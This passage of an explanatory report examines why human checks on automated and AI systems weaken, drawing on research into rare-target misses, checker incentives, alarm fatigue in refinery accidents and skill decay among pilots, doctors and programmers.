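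Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew wide attention to the low prevalence effect in 2005. When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Unlike the vigilance decrement, the effect doesn't require a long watch or signals that vanish, and it happens even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

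The best test with experienced inspectors comes from a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but motivation is an unlikely explanation, because one would expect radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

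Searchers seem to change in two ways when targets are rare. They stop sooner, after looking at fewer objects, as eye-tracking research in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows. They also raise their response threshold, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in the threshold, of about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity (d′). Professionals were no less affected than novices.

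A higher threshold could partly explain why a second check weakens when a machine checks first. The students in the robot experiment uncovered about as much of each board as the others, so they did not stop sooner, but they may have wanted more evidence before adding a mark of their own. In Cymek's letter searches, second checkers who could see earlier marks averaged 0.4 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, which also suggests a higher threshold.

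The effect does not always appear, and it may be smaller than these numbers. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which participants were no more likely to miss rare lesions, perhaps because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most factory inspectors don't get feedback like that, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them.

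When a machine catches more defects, the person checking after it sees fewer of them. Suppose 1% of parts are defective, and an operator inspects every part the camera passes, spending five seconds on each, for seven hours a shift.

| Camera's detection rate | Defective parts among those it passes | How often the operator meets one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 991 | about 5 times a shift |
| 99% | 1 in 9,901 | about once in 2 shifts |
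| 99.9% | 1 in 99,001 | about once in 20 shifts |

Most of the experiments Caruso and colleagues combined used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, so they are a poor guide to what an operator would miss at a prevalence of 1 in 99,001. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives some evidence on very rare targets from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

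Fewer defects can reach customers even when the operator's miss rate rises. When the camera improves from catching 90% of defects to catching 99%, the operator has a tenth as many to find. An operator who used to miss 12% of them can't have a miss rate ten times higher, so fewer defects must get through. Smaller improvements are less certain to help. In the game, the miss rate was about nine times higher for the very rare items, which were at least six times rarer. If an operator's miss rate rose ninefold when a camera upgrade made a type of defect six times rarer, about 50% more of those defects would get through than before.

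### Why careful checking gets expensive

So far, inspectors have reduced their effort without deciding to. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, asked in 2025 what happens if inspectors calculate whether effort is worth their while. They found that the more reliable the AI becomes, the more a firm has to pay people to check it, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and generalises the argument.

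In Yin and colleagues' version, the AI is wrong with probability *p*. A worker chooses an effort *e*, which costs them *c*(*e*), and finds an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is therefore correct with probability

1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))

The employer can't see the effort and pays for results. If the payment is *R* for each correct output, the worker gains *Rpq*(*e*) from checking and loses *c*(*e*). The best choice is the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it earned:

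*Rpq*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), so *R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*pq*′(*e*))

To keep the same effort when *p* falls to a tenth of its value, the employer has to make *R* ten times larger.

The payment needed to make checking worthwhile for the worker rises quickly as faults become rarer. Suppose a check costs the worker $0.50 of effort and finds 80% of faults. The worker will check only if 0.8*pR* is at least $0.50, where *p* is the fault rate and *R* is the payment, so the payment must be at least $0.625/*p*. That is $62.50 at one fault in 100 items and $625 at one in 1,000. The employer pays this for almost every item, because the AI gets almost every item right and the worker collects whether or not they checked. If each fault that gets through costs the plant $400, a check saves an average of only $3.20 an item at the higher fault rate and $0.32 at the lower one.

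A fine would be much cheaper than a bonus. A worker who loses $62.50 for each fault they let through has the same incentive to check as one offered the bonus, and at one fault in 100 the expected fine is only 12.5 cents an item. But in the model, payments can't fall below zero, and if faults fell to one in 10,000, the fine would have to be $6,250, which real employers would struggle to collect. The paradox rests partly on this limit to what an employer can take from a worker who has failed to check.

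More sophisticated bonuses, such as a monthly bonus paid only if accuracy stays above some level, help but don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that rewards accuracy alone, the required pay grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. However, the minimum pay they prove is necessary under such rules rises much more slowly than the minimum for simple bonuses. For a risk-neutral worker, it is proportional to log(1/*p*), so it doubles when faults fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000, while the minimum for simple bonuses rises a hundredfold. They propose planting known errors and paying people for finding them, which makes the reward independent of how often the AI fails.

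The model explains why a bonus for accuracy may do little, but its worker cares only about money and effort, and real people are more diligent. The students in the robot experiment received course credit, with no bonus for finding defects. In the model they would have had no reason to search, yet they spent about 90 minutes uncovering most of every board and found two-thirds of the defects that the robot missed. Most factory inspectors also earn a wage and work near supervisors and colleagues who can see at least some of what they do. The model leaves out reasons for effort other than pay, so it can't show how quickly they fade.

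Firms that take the calculation seriously may delay adopting the AI, run it unchecked and accept the failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work. A better option is an AI whose weaknesses people can recognise. Suppose it makes one error in 1,000 items, all within a recognisable 2% of items. The error rate among those items is one in 20, and the bonus needed to make checking them worthwhile falls from $625 to $12.50.

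*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from experimental evidence. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, and the best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. The moulding line described earlier works this way. However, the policy depends on how reliable the AI's confidence is, and it does nothing about silent failures.

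### Showing the inspector where to look

Making each check easier also reduces the pay required, as Cachon points out in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested one way to make checks easier in a Siemens electronics factory. The 48 participants were all the workers available on one shift. Each had 35 minutes to judge 200 product images, with a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The study compared workers who had only these aids with workers who also saw a heatmap, which coloured the places where the AI had located a possible defect.

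The results are the best evidence that a person can inspect well alongside a machine. The table compares both groups to the AI working alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns, and the figures for good products were calculated from the reported values in the other columns.

| Who inspects | Defective products rejected | Good products accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
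| AI alone | 92.9% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 99.6% | 96.3% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done by itself. They overruled about 6.5% of its correct judgements, compared with 1.4% for workers with heatmaps, which is closer to distrust than to complacency. The workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong judgements, compared with 86.4% for the others, and spent no longer on each image.

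Even so, the workers with heatmaps rejected almost exactly the same share of defective products as the AI alone. They did better than the AI because they accepted good products that it would have rejected. A heatmap helps with this because a worker can look at the coloured spot and see that it is only dust. It helps less with a silent failure, where the AI misses a defect and colours nothing.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the comparison with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the share of diseased images they detected stayed at 90.4%. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the AI's correct judgements (82.1% instead of 72.4%) and overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). The heatmaps seem to have made these radiologists more likely to accept the AI's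 judgement whether it was right or wrong.

Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so they can't show whether the score made people search less carefully than they would have alone. They also lasted at most 35 minutes. A heatmap that draws a worker's eye to the right spot on the first day might, after a year, lead the worker to check only the areas it highlights.

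## How frequent alarms lose their effect

An alarm lets an operator do other work instead of checking a gauge every few seconds, but it only helps if people keep responding to it. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond to warnings more slowly, or not at all, after many false or unimportant ones. Even a detector with very good specifications can cause it.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

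Suppose a moulding machine has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 cycles. A sensor detects 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of normal cycles. In 100,000 cycles there are 100 faults, and the sensor detects 95 of them. It also gives 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 normal cycles. The operator hears 2,093 alarms, and only 95 of them, about 4.5%, are real.

If a share *p* of cycles is faulty, the sensor detects a share *h* of faults, and it gives a false alarm in a share *f* of normal cycles, then the share of alarms that are real is

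*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table uses the same sensor throughout and changes only how often the machine goes wrong.

| Faulty cycles | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 210 |

A plant that makes faults ten times rarer through better maintenance can therefore make each alarm about ten times less likely to be real. Even a sensor that caught every fault would raise the share of real alarms only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

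The absence of an alarm, however, is very reliable, since only 5 of the 97,907 cycles without one contain a fault. An operator who learns from experience will correctly come to doubt the alarms and to trust that a cycle without one has no fault.

### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

People tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have been right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The 138 students in the experiment also had a demanding hand-eye task to do. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, while about 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

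*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found a more complicated pattern. In four experiments, 256 students worked in a simulated chemical plant where an alarm went off when software judged a container of product to be bad. The students could send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. The researchers varied how many containers were bad so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real.

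In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of trials, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were real. Individual students differed widely, although the averages look like matching. Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

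Ignoring every alarm was the best policy for many of these students. If 30% of alarms are real and both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, as they did in the experiment, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. Someone who matches the rate of real alarms by answering 30% at random is right only 58% of the time, because without further information they can't tell which alarms to answer.

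In a factory, a missed fault and a needless response rarely do equal harm. When 4.5% of alarms are real, responding to every one is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than 21 times as much harm as a needless response. But the burden of needless responses falls on the operator, whose work is interrupted by trips to the machine, while most of the harm from a missed fault falls on the company. So an operator may reasonably stop responding well before stopping is in the company's interest.

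### A way to check the alarm

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was bad. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other work. Very few of them ignored many alarms. Even when only 10% of the alarms were real, they checked most of them, and their decisions were right 98% of the time. But checking slowed their other work. They completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 for students in the first experiment who had similarly unreliable alarms.

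Making the check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a larger effect, as extra work did in the gauge-monitoring experiments. With the third task, when 10% of alarms were real, the students ignored most alarms, and three out of 12 ignored more than 90%. A plant that gives operators a quick way to verify alarms may therefore lose much of the benefit if it also gives them another machine to look after.

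The students acted without checking on most alarms that had a 90% chance of being real, but they checked most alarms that had a 90% chance of being false. They seem to have minded a missed fault more than a wasted response, even though they lost the same number of points for each.

These experiments are a good guide to how people respond to an alarm when they know how reliable it is, because the researchers told participants the reliability. They are a weaker guide to how people respond after a year, because each block of trials lasted about 13 minutes. The alarms were also more believable than many in actual use, because at least 10% of them were correct.

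### Acknowledging and silencing

Hospitals have better evidence about people with long experience of bad alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a study of nurses in children's and newborn intensive care, cites research in which 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms were false or clinically insignificant. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before training and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, then dealing with its cause or informing a doctor. The rest of the time, the nurses responded late, ignored the alarm, silenced it, or switched it off without investigating.

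Factory control systems allow much the same behaviour. An operator can press a button to acknowledge an alarm, which stops the horn but leaves the fault in place. If the plant logs only acknowledgements, an operator who investigates every alarm and one who simply presses the button will look equally diligent. (People may come to approve permission requests from AI agents in the same way.)

In a study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reported in HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. They seem to have judged which alarms were likely to matter, which is sensible as long as they can recognise the dangerous ones. Response times also rose by 15% with every hour of a shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to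 respond in the ninth hour as in the first.

Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues, who conducted the study, suggested that long-term exposure to alarms that need no action may matter more than recent exposure. If so, a quiet week would not restore an operator's response to a machine that has given false alarms for years. The study can't show whether this is true because it did not follow nurses as their exposure built up.

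### Milford Haven

An alarm flood is a burst of more alarms than the people on duty can handle. It can overwhelm even an operator who trusts the alarms and has never had a false one, because there is too little time to respond. Many alarms in a flood may be true. If a pump fails, for instance, the resulting low flow, low pressure and rising temperature can each set off separate alarms further down the line.

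The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is the standard example. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the sequence:

1. On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down the unit that supplied the others with feed.
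2. During the morning, staff also shut down all the units of the neighbouring cracking plant except one, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.
3. In that unit, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut. The control system showed the valve as open.
4. The vessel filled up, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas.
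5. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. An outlet pipe broke at the drum that collects liquid before the flare, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped.
6. The cloud found a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until the evening of 26 July.

Staff faced a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours, according to HSE's guidance on alarm management. The regulator's full 1997 report records that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. At 25 alarms a minute, each operator had less than five seconds per alarm, even if they split them evenly.

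The operators needed to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. No single alarm could show this, and the valve reading was wrong. The control room displays also lacked a process overview that might have made the mismatch obvious. HSE lists other causes, including poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but they would still have had to recognise that the valve reading was false.

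### Toledo, 28 years later

On 20 September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after a similar flood of alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. At the peak, operators faced 281 alarms in ten minutes, according to AIHA (2024), a professional association for workplace health. The board concluded that the alarms contributed to delays and errors.

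An emergency shutdown that morning had left fewer places to send naphtha, a flammable liquid. Pressure in one tower stayed above its alarm point for about eight hours. In the evening, a control room operator opened a valve to lower the level in one drum, and naphtha overflowed through another unit into a drum in the fuel gas system. Two workers drained it onto the ground, perhaps believing it was a non-flammable solution, and the vapour ignited. One operator told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the crew had seen the situation as a "normal upset", as people used to working through alarms might.

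The flood of alarms also hid a failure in one of the level instruments on the fuel gas drum. Engineers had calibrated it for a heavier liquid, so its reading never reached the highest alarm point, even when the drum was full of naphtha. The refinery had no automatic shut-off and relied on alarms and operators to prevent this kind of overflow, although engineers normally limit how much they count on an operator's response when they assess safety.

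### How many alarms are too many?

The usual benchmarks for alarm rates come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body. The publication recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes for each operator in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood.

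The limit for upsets is close to what people can physically do. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of video recordings of operators in a training simulator. That analysis estimated that dealing with an alarm takes about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy for no more than 80% of the time, they should have about a minute for each alarm.

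Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The table shows how they classified average alarm rates, using EEMUA's categories and adding one of their own to fill a gap.

| Average alarms per ten minutes | Rating | Consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | About a third |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | About a quarter |
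| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | The remaining two-fifths or so, across all three ratings |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | |
| Over 10 | Very likely unacceptable | |

The median was 1.77 alarms every ten minutes. Results for floods were much worse. All 37 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had a period with more than 100. Only two consoles came close to staying below ten throughout, possibly because nothing went badly wrong there while the researchers were collecting data.

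The averages included upsets, so they overstate the rate in normal running. But companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, because those had the best records. The survey is also more than 20 years old, and little comparable public data from many sites has appeared since. The single accident at Toledo shows that severe floods still happen, but not how common they are.

A monthly average can almost completely hide a flood of alarms. If a console has 0.5 alarms every ten minutes for a month, apart from one 12-hour period with 3,712 alarms, its monthly average is about 1.4 every ten minutes, which counts as "manageable". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that, after the fire, the Board told the refinery not to rely on a single monthly average. The refinery's new owner now measures floods daily and monthly, according to the Board's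 *Board Action Report* (2025).

The other main standard is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) published in 2009 and revised in 2016. ISA has started on a third edition. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked for the standard to include targets for the number, length, size and peak rate of individual alarm floods. ISA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025, according to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

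All of these targets count real and false alarms alike. If the moulding machine from the earlier example takes 30 seconds per cycle, its sensor gives about 20 alarms in an eight-hour shift, or 0.4 every ten minutes. That rate is well within the benchmark for normal running, but only about one of the 20 alarms is real. Operators can therefore learn to ignore alarms even in a plant with an acceptable alarm rate.

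### Giving every alarm a purpose

Alarm rationalisation is a review of every alarm in a control system. For each one, a team decides what the operator should do when it sounds and whether there is enough time to do it. HSE says every alarm should be relevant and have a defined response. If nobody can name a response, the team can remove the alarm or log the event instead. Many plants also track their "worst actors", the few alarms that go off most often, and repair or remove them.

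Reising and Montgomery report large reductions at individual sites:

- One site cut its average alarm rate by nearly 40% by dealing with its worst actors, many of which were duplicates or merely reported a harmless change of status.
- Another had been rationalising alarms for ten years and still had high rates. It cut them by about 75% in six months after it began to monitor alarms routinely and deal with the worst actors.
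- A third cut its rate by about a third through rationalisation, even though the number of configured alarms rose by nearly 20%. Monthly work on the worst actors then brought the rate down to about 6% of its original level by the third year.

At the third site, most of the improvement came from the monthly work, which makes sense because staff can't tell from a review on paper which sensors will start to stick later. A statistical analysis of all the consoles also linked rationalisation and frequent tracking of worst actors to lower alarm rates. Alarm rates were higher on consoles where staff monitored the average rate more often, perhaps because plants watch their worst consoles most closely.

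The site that achieved the 75% reduction still had alarm floods after major upsets. Repairing a faulty sensor does little to prevent them when hundreds of working sensors respond to the same breakdown. Reising and Montgomery suggest alarms that adapt to the state of the plant. For example, a low-flow alarm would stay silent when someone has deliberately switched off the pump. The software must identify the plant's state correctly, which is hardest during an upset.

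The success stories came from the companies themselves. Lowering the alarm rate is meant to help operators catch more faults, and it should, but none of the stories reports whether they did.

### When fewer alarms mean more misses

Removing duplicate alarms doesn't cause real problems to be missed, but making a sensor less sensitive can. A sensor's threshold, like an inspector's, involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) describes this trade-off in warning systems.

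Suppose engineers raise the threshold on the moulding machine's sensor until half of its alarms are real. If the sensor's readings follow bell curves, as in the earlier calculation of d′, it will detect only about 69% of faults instead of 95%. The table shows what happens to 100 faults in 100,000 cycles.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 95 | 69 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 70 |
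| Faults caught if the operator checks every alarm | 95 | 69 |
| Faults caught if the operator answers in proportion to the share that are real | 4 | 35 |

An operator who checks every alarm catches more faults with a sensitive threshold, but one who responds to alarms in proportion to their accuracy catches about eight times as many with a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold is also better if it leads the operator to check every alarm and the operator would otherwise have checked fewer than about 73% of them. A plant therefore needs to know how its operators respond to alarms before it changes the threshold, and it may do better to first give them a quick way to check alarms.

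Manzey and colleagues mention a compromise, in which the system indicates how likely each alarm is to be real. The sensor could give a red warning above the strict threshold and an amber one between the two thresholds. Half of the red warnings would be real, so operators would have good reason to respond to them. The 26 faults that the strict threshold misses would trigger amber warnings. But only 1.3% of the about 1,950 amber warnings would be real, and operators might soon learn to ignore them all.

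## How the skills needed to intervene decline

An operator who spots a fault still has to find the cause and fix it. Without practice, operators get worse at both, which is known as skill decay. This can go unnoticed for years, because an operator whose machine runs well seldom has to use these skills.

### What an operator can lose

An operator on the moulding line needs the manual skills to restart the machine and bring its pressure back into range. They need the diagnostic skill to work out from a dull patch that the mould is too cold, when several other faults could leave a similar mark. They also need to know this particular plant, where one temperature sensor might read four degrees low or the machine might take an hour to settle after a weekend.

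An operator's knowledge of the plant can go out of date as well as fade. Engineers replace sensors and change materials while the software runs the machine, so even an operator who forgets nothing may remember the machine as it used to be. Training on a general-purpose simulator can't fix this, and experiments can't easily measure it because they usually give everyone the same simulated plant.

Workers who join the line after automation never learned to run it manually, so a refresher course can't restore those skills. Bainbridge's argument that taking over requires more skill than routine operation therefore applies most strongly to them.

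### How fast people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people straight after training and again after a period without practice. On average, people scored 0.95 standard deviations lower the second time, so the average person did about as well as the 17th-worst of 100 people had just after training. The loss was larger for mental tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75), and larger for accuracy (1.00) than for speed (0.32). An operator's speed after a long gap is therefore a poor guide to whether they still get the steps right.

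These averages are weak evidence of how much skill an operator loses after a year without running a machine by hand, because 88% of the results came from laboratory studies and half came from gaps of a week or less. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year, with an average loss of 1.27. The average loss was also larger after one to two weeks than after one to three months, presumably because the studies used different tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear link between the loss and the length of the gap.

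The best estimates of how fast skills decline come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedures that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months.

A simple retention curve based on the accuracy figure gives the share of the training gain that remains after *t* months without practice:

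*R*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/6.5)

The curve falls quickly at first and then flattens, as forgetting curves usually do, but the meta-analysis estimated a constant loss per month, which gives a straight line. The table compares the two, with the line drawn through the curve's halfway point. Zero means the person is back where they were before training.

| Months without practice | Gain left, curve | Gain left, straight line |
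|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% |
| 6.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 28% | 8% |
| 24 | 8% | 0% |

The assumed shape of the decline hardly matters for the first six months but matters a lot after a year. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, estimated that people lose the whole gain in one to two and a half years. That estimate also assumes a steady monthly loss, so it can't show which shape is right.

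### Taking over three times a year

Suppose an operator restarts the moulding machine by hand every four months, and each restart fully restores the skill. Just before each restart, the operator retains 65% of the original gain, according to the curve. But a single hurried restart probably doesn't restore the skill fully. If it restores only half of what the operator has lost, the level just before each restart eventually settles at about 48%. All these numbers are illustrative.

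| Manual restarts a year | Gain left before the next one, if each restores everything | Gain left before the next one, if each restores half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 16% |
| 3 | 65% | 48% |
| 12 | 90% | 82% |

Breakdowns come at irregular intervals. If restarts happen at random and average three a year, about one in five will follow a gap of more than 6.5 months. By then the operator has less than half of the gain left, even if we generously assume that each restart restores all of it. A plant that relies on real breakdowns to keep its operators in practice will sometimes have several close together and then none for months.

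The curve describes people who stop practising altogether, whereas operators still watch the machine and may follow what it is doing. Airline pilots are in a similar position, and researchers have studied them in more detail.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off.

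The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well. During the arrival phase, they strayed from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases when flying without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot on. They left the assigned course only once.

Navigation was much worse. When the pilots had to work without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged where to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error. They tended to go wrong when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, but had little trouble with the equipment.

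The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly switched off the system that would have announced the failure. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. An operator who answers every alarm could, like these pilots, notice a problem without resolving it.

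Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so their results can't prove a decline. Some of the pilots may never have been good at this kind of navigation. Casner and colleagues also describe an older experiment that had a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The trainees' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

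Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that following the automation closely may preserve cognitive skills. If so, factory operators could practise just by watching attentively. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Weaker navigators may also be more inclined to leave navigation to the computer, which would explain the correlation without attention preserving skill.

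### The colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed evidence on AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on for some days and off for others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

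Lack of practice is an unlikely cause of this apparent skill decay. The doctors performed only 18% fewer colonoscopies without AI in the second period than in the first, so they were still getting plenty of practice, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. If so, the change is closer to complacency that persists when the AI is off. A refresher course might then do little, because the doctors would still know how to search.

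The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. They still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every other factor.

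Doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had achieved without it. This is surprising, because 20 randomised trials had found that such AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less attentive in general. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers called the work hypothesis-generating in a later reply to letters.

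To show that AI caused the decline, researchers would need to randomly assign the AI to some doctors or clinics and not others, wait several months, and test both groups without it. The clinics did randomise AI use, but only after the AI was introduced, so this can't show what caused the difference between the periods before and after.

### Learning with an AI that does the work

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. They can therefore show causal effects, but only over minutes or days. Most provide more evidence about newcomers who never acquire a skill than about veterans who lose one.

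In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but they weren't significantly faster on average. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone overseeing an AI programmer most needs.

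Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who let the AI write everything averaged 39%, while those who had it generate code and then asked questions until they understood the result averaged 86%. However, people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored well whatever they did. The groups were also small, with 26 people split across six patterns of use, or about four in each.

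The AI seems to reduce learning rather than speed up forgetting. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) studied 55 first-year students who wrote three short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less about the work.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall immediately | 41% | 53% |
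| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days, and the gap between them was there from the start. Some questions were about details of the submitted programs, though, and people remember less about code they didn't write.

AI can also affect skills that people already have. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues had adults solve fraction problems and gave some of them an AI chatbot that knew the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. But the AI had probably helped weak participants pass the screening meant to exclude them, which left more of them in the AI group. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this flaw, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%).

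The smaller difference is more reliable. It appeared after about 15 minutes, too soon for ordinary forgetting. People may have warmed up less, or they may have resented losing their helper and tried less hard, since wrong answers carried no penalty.

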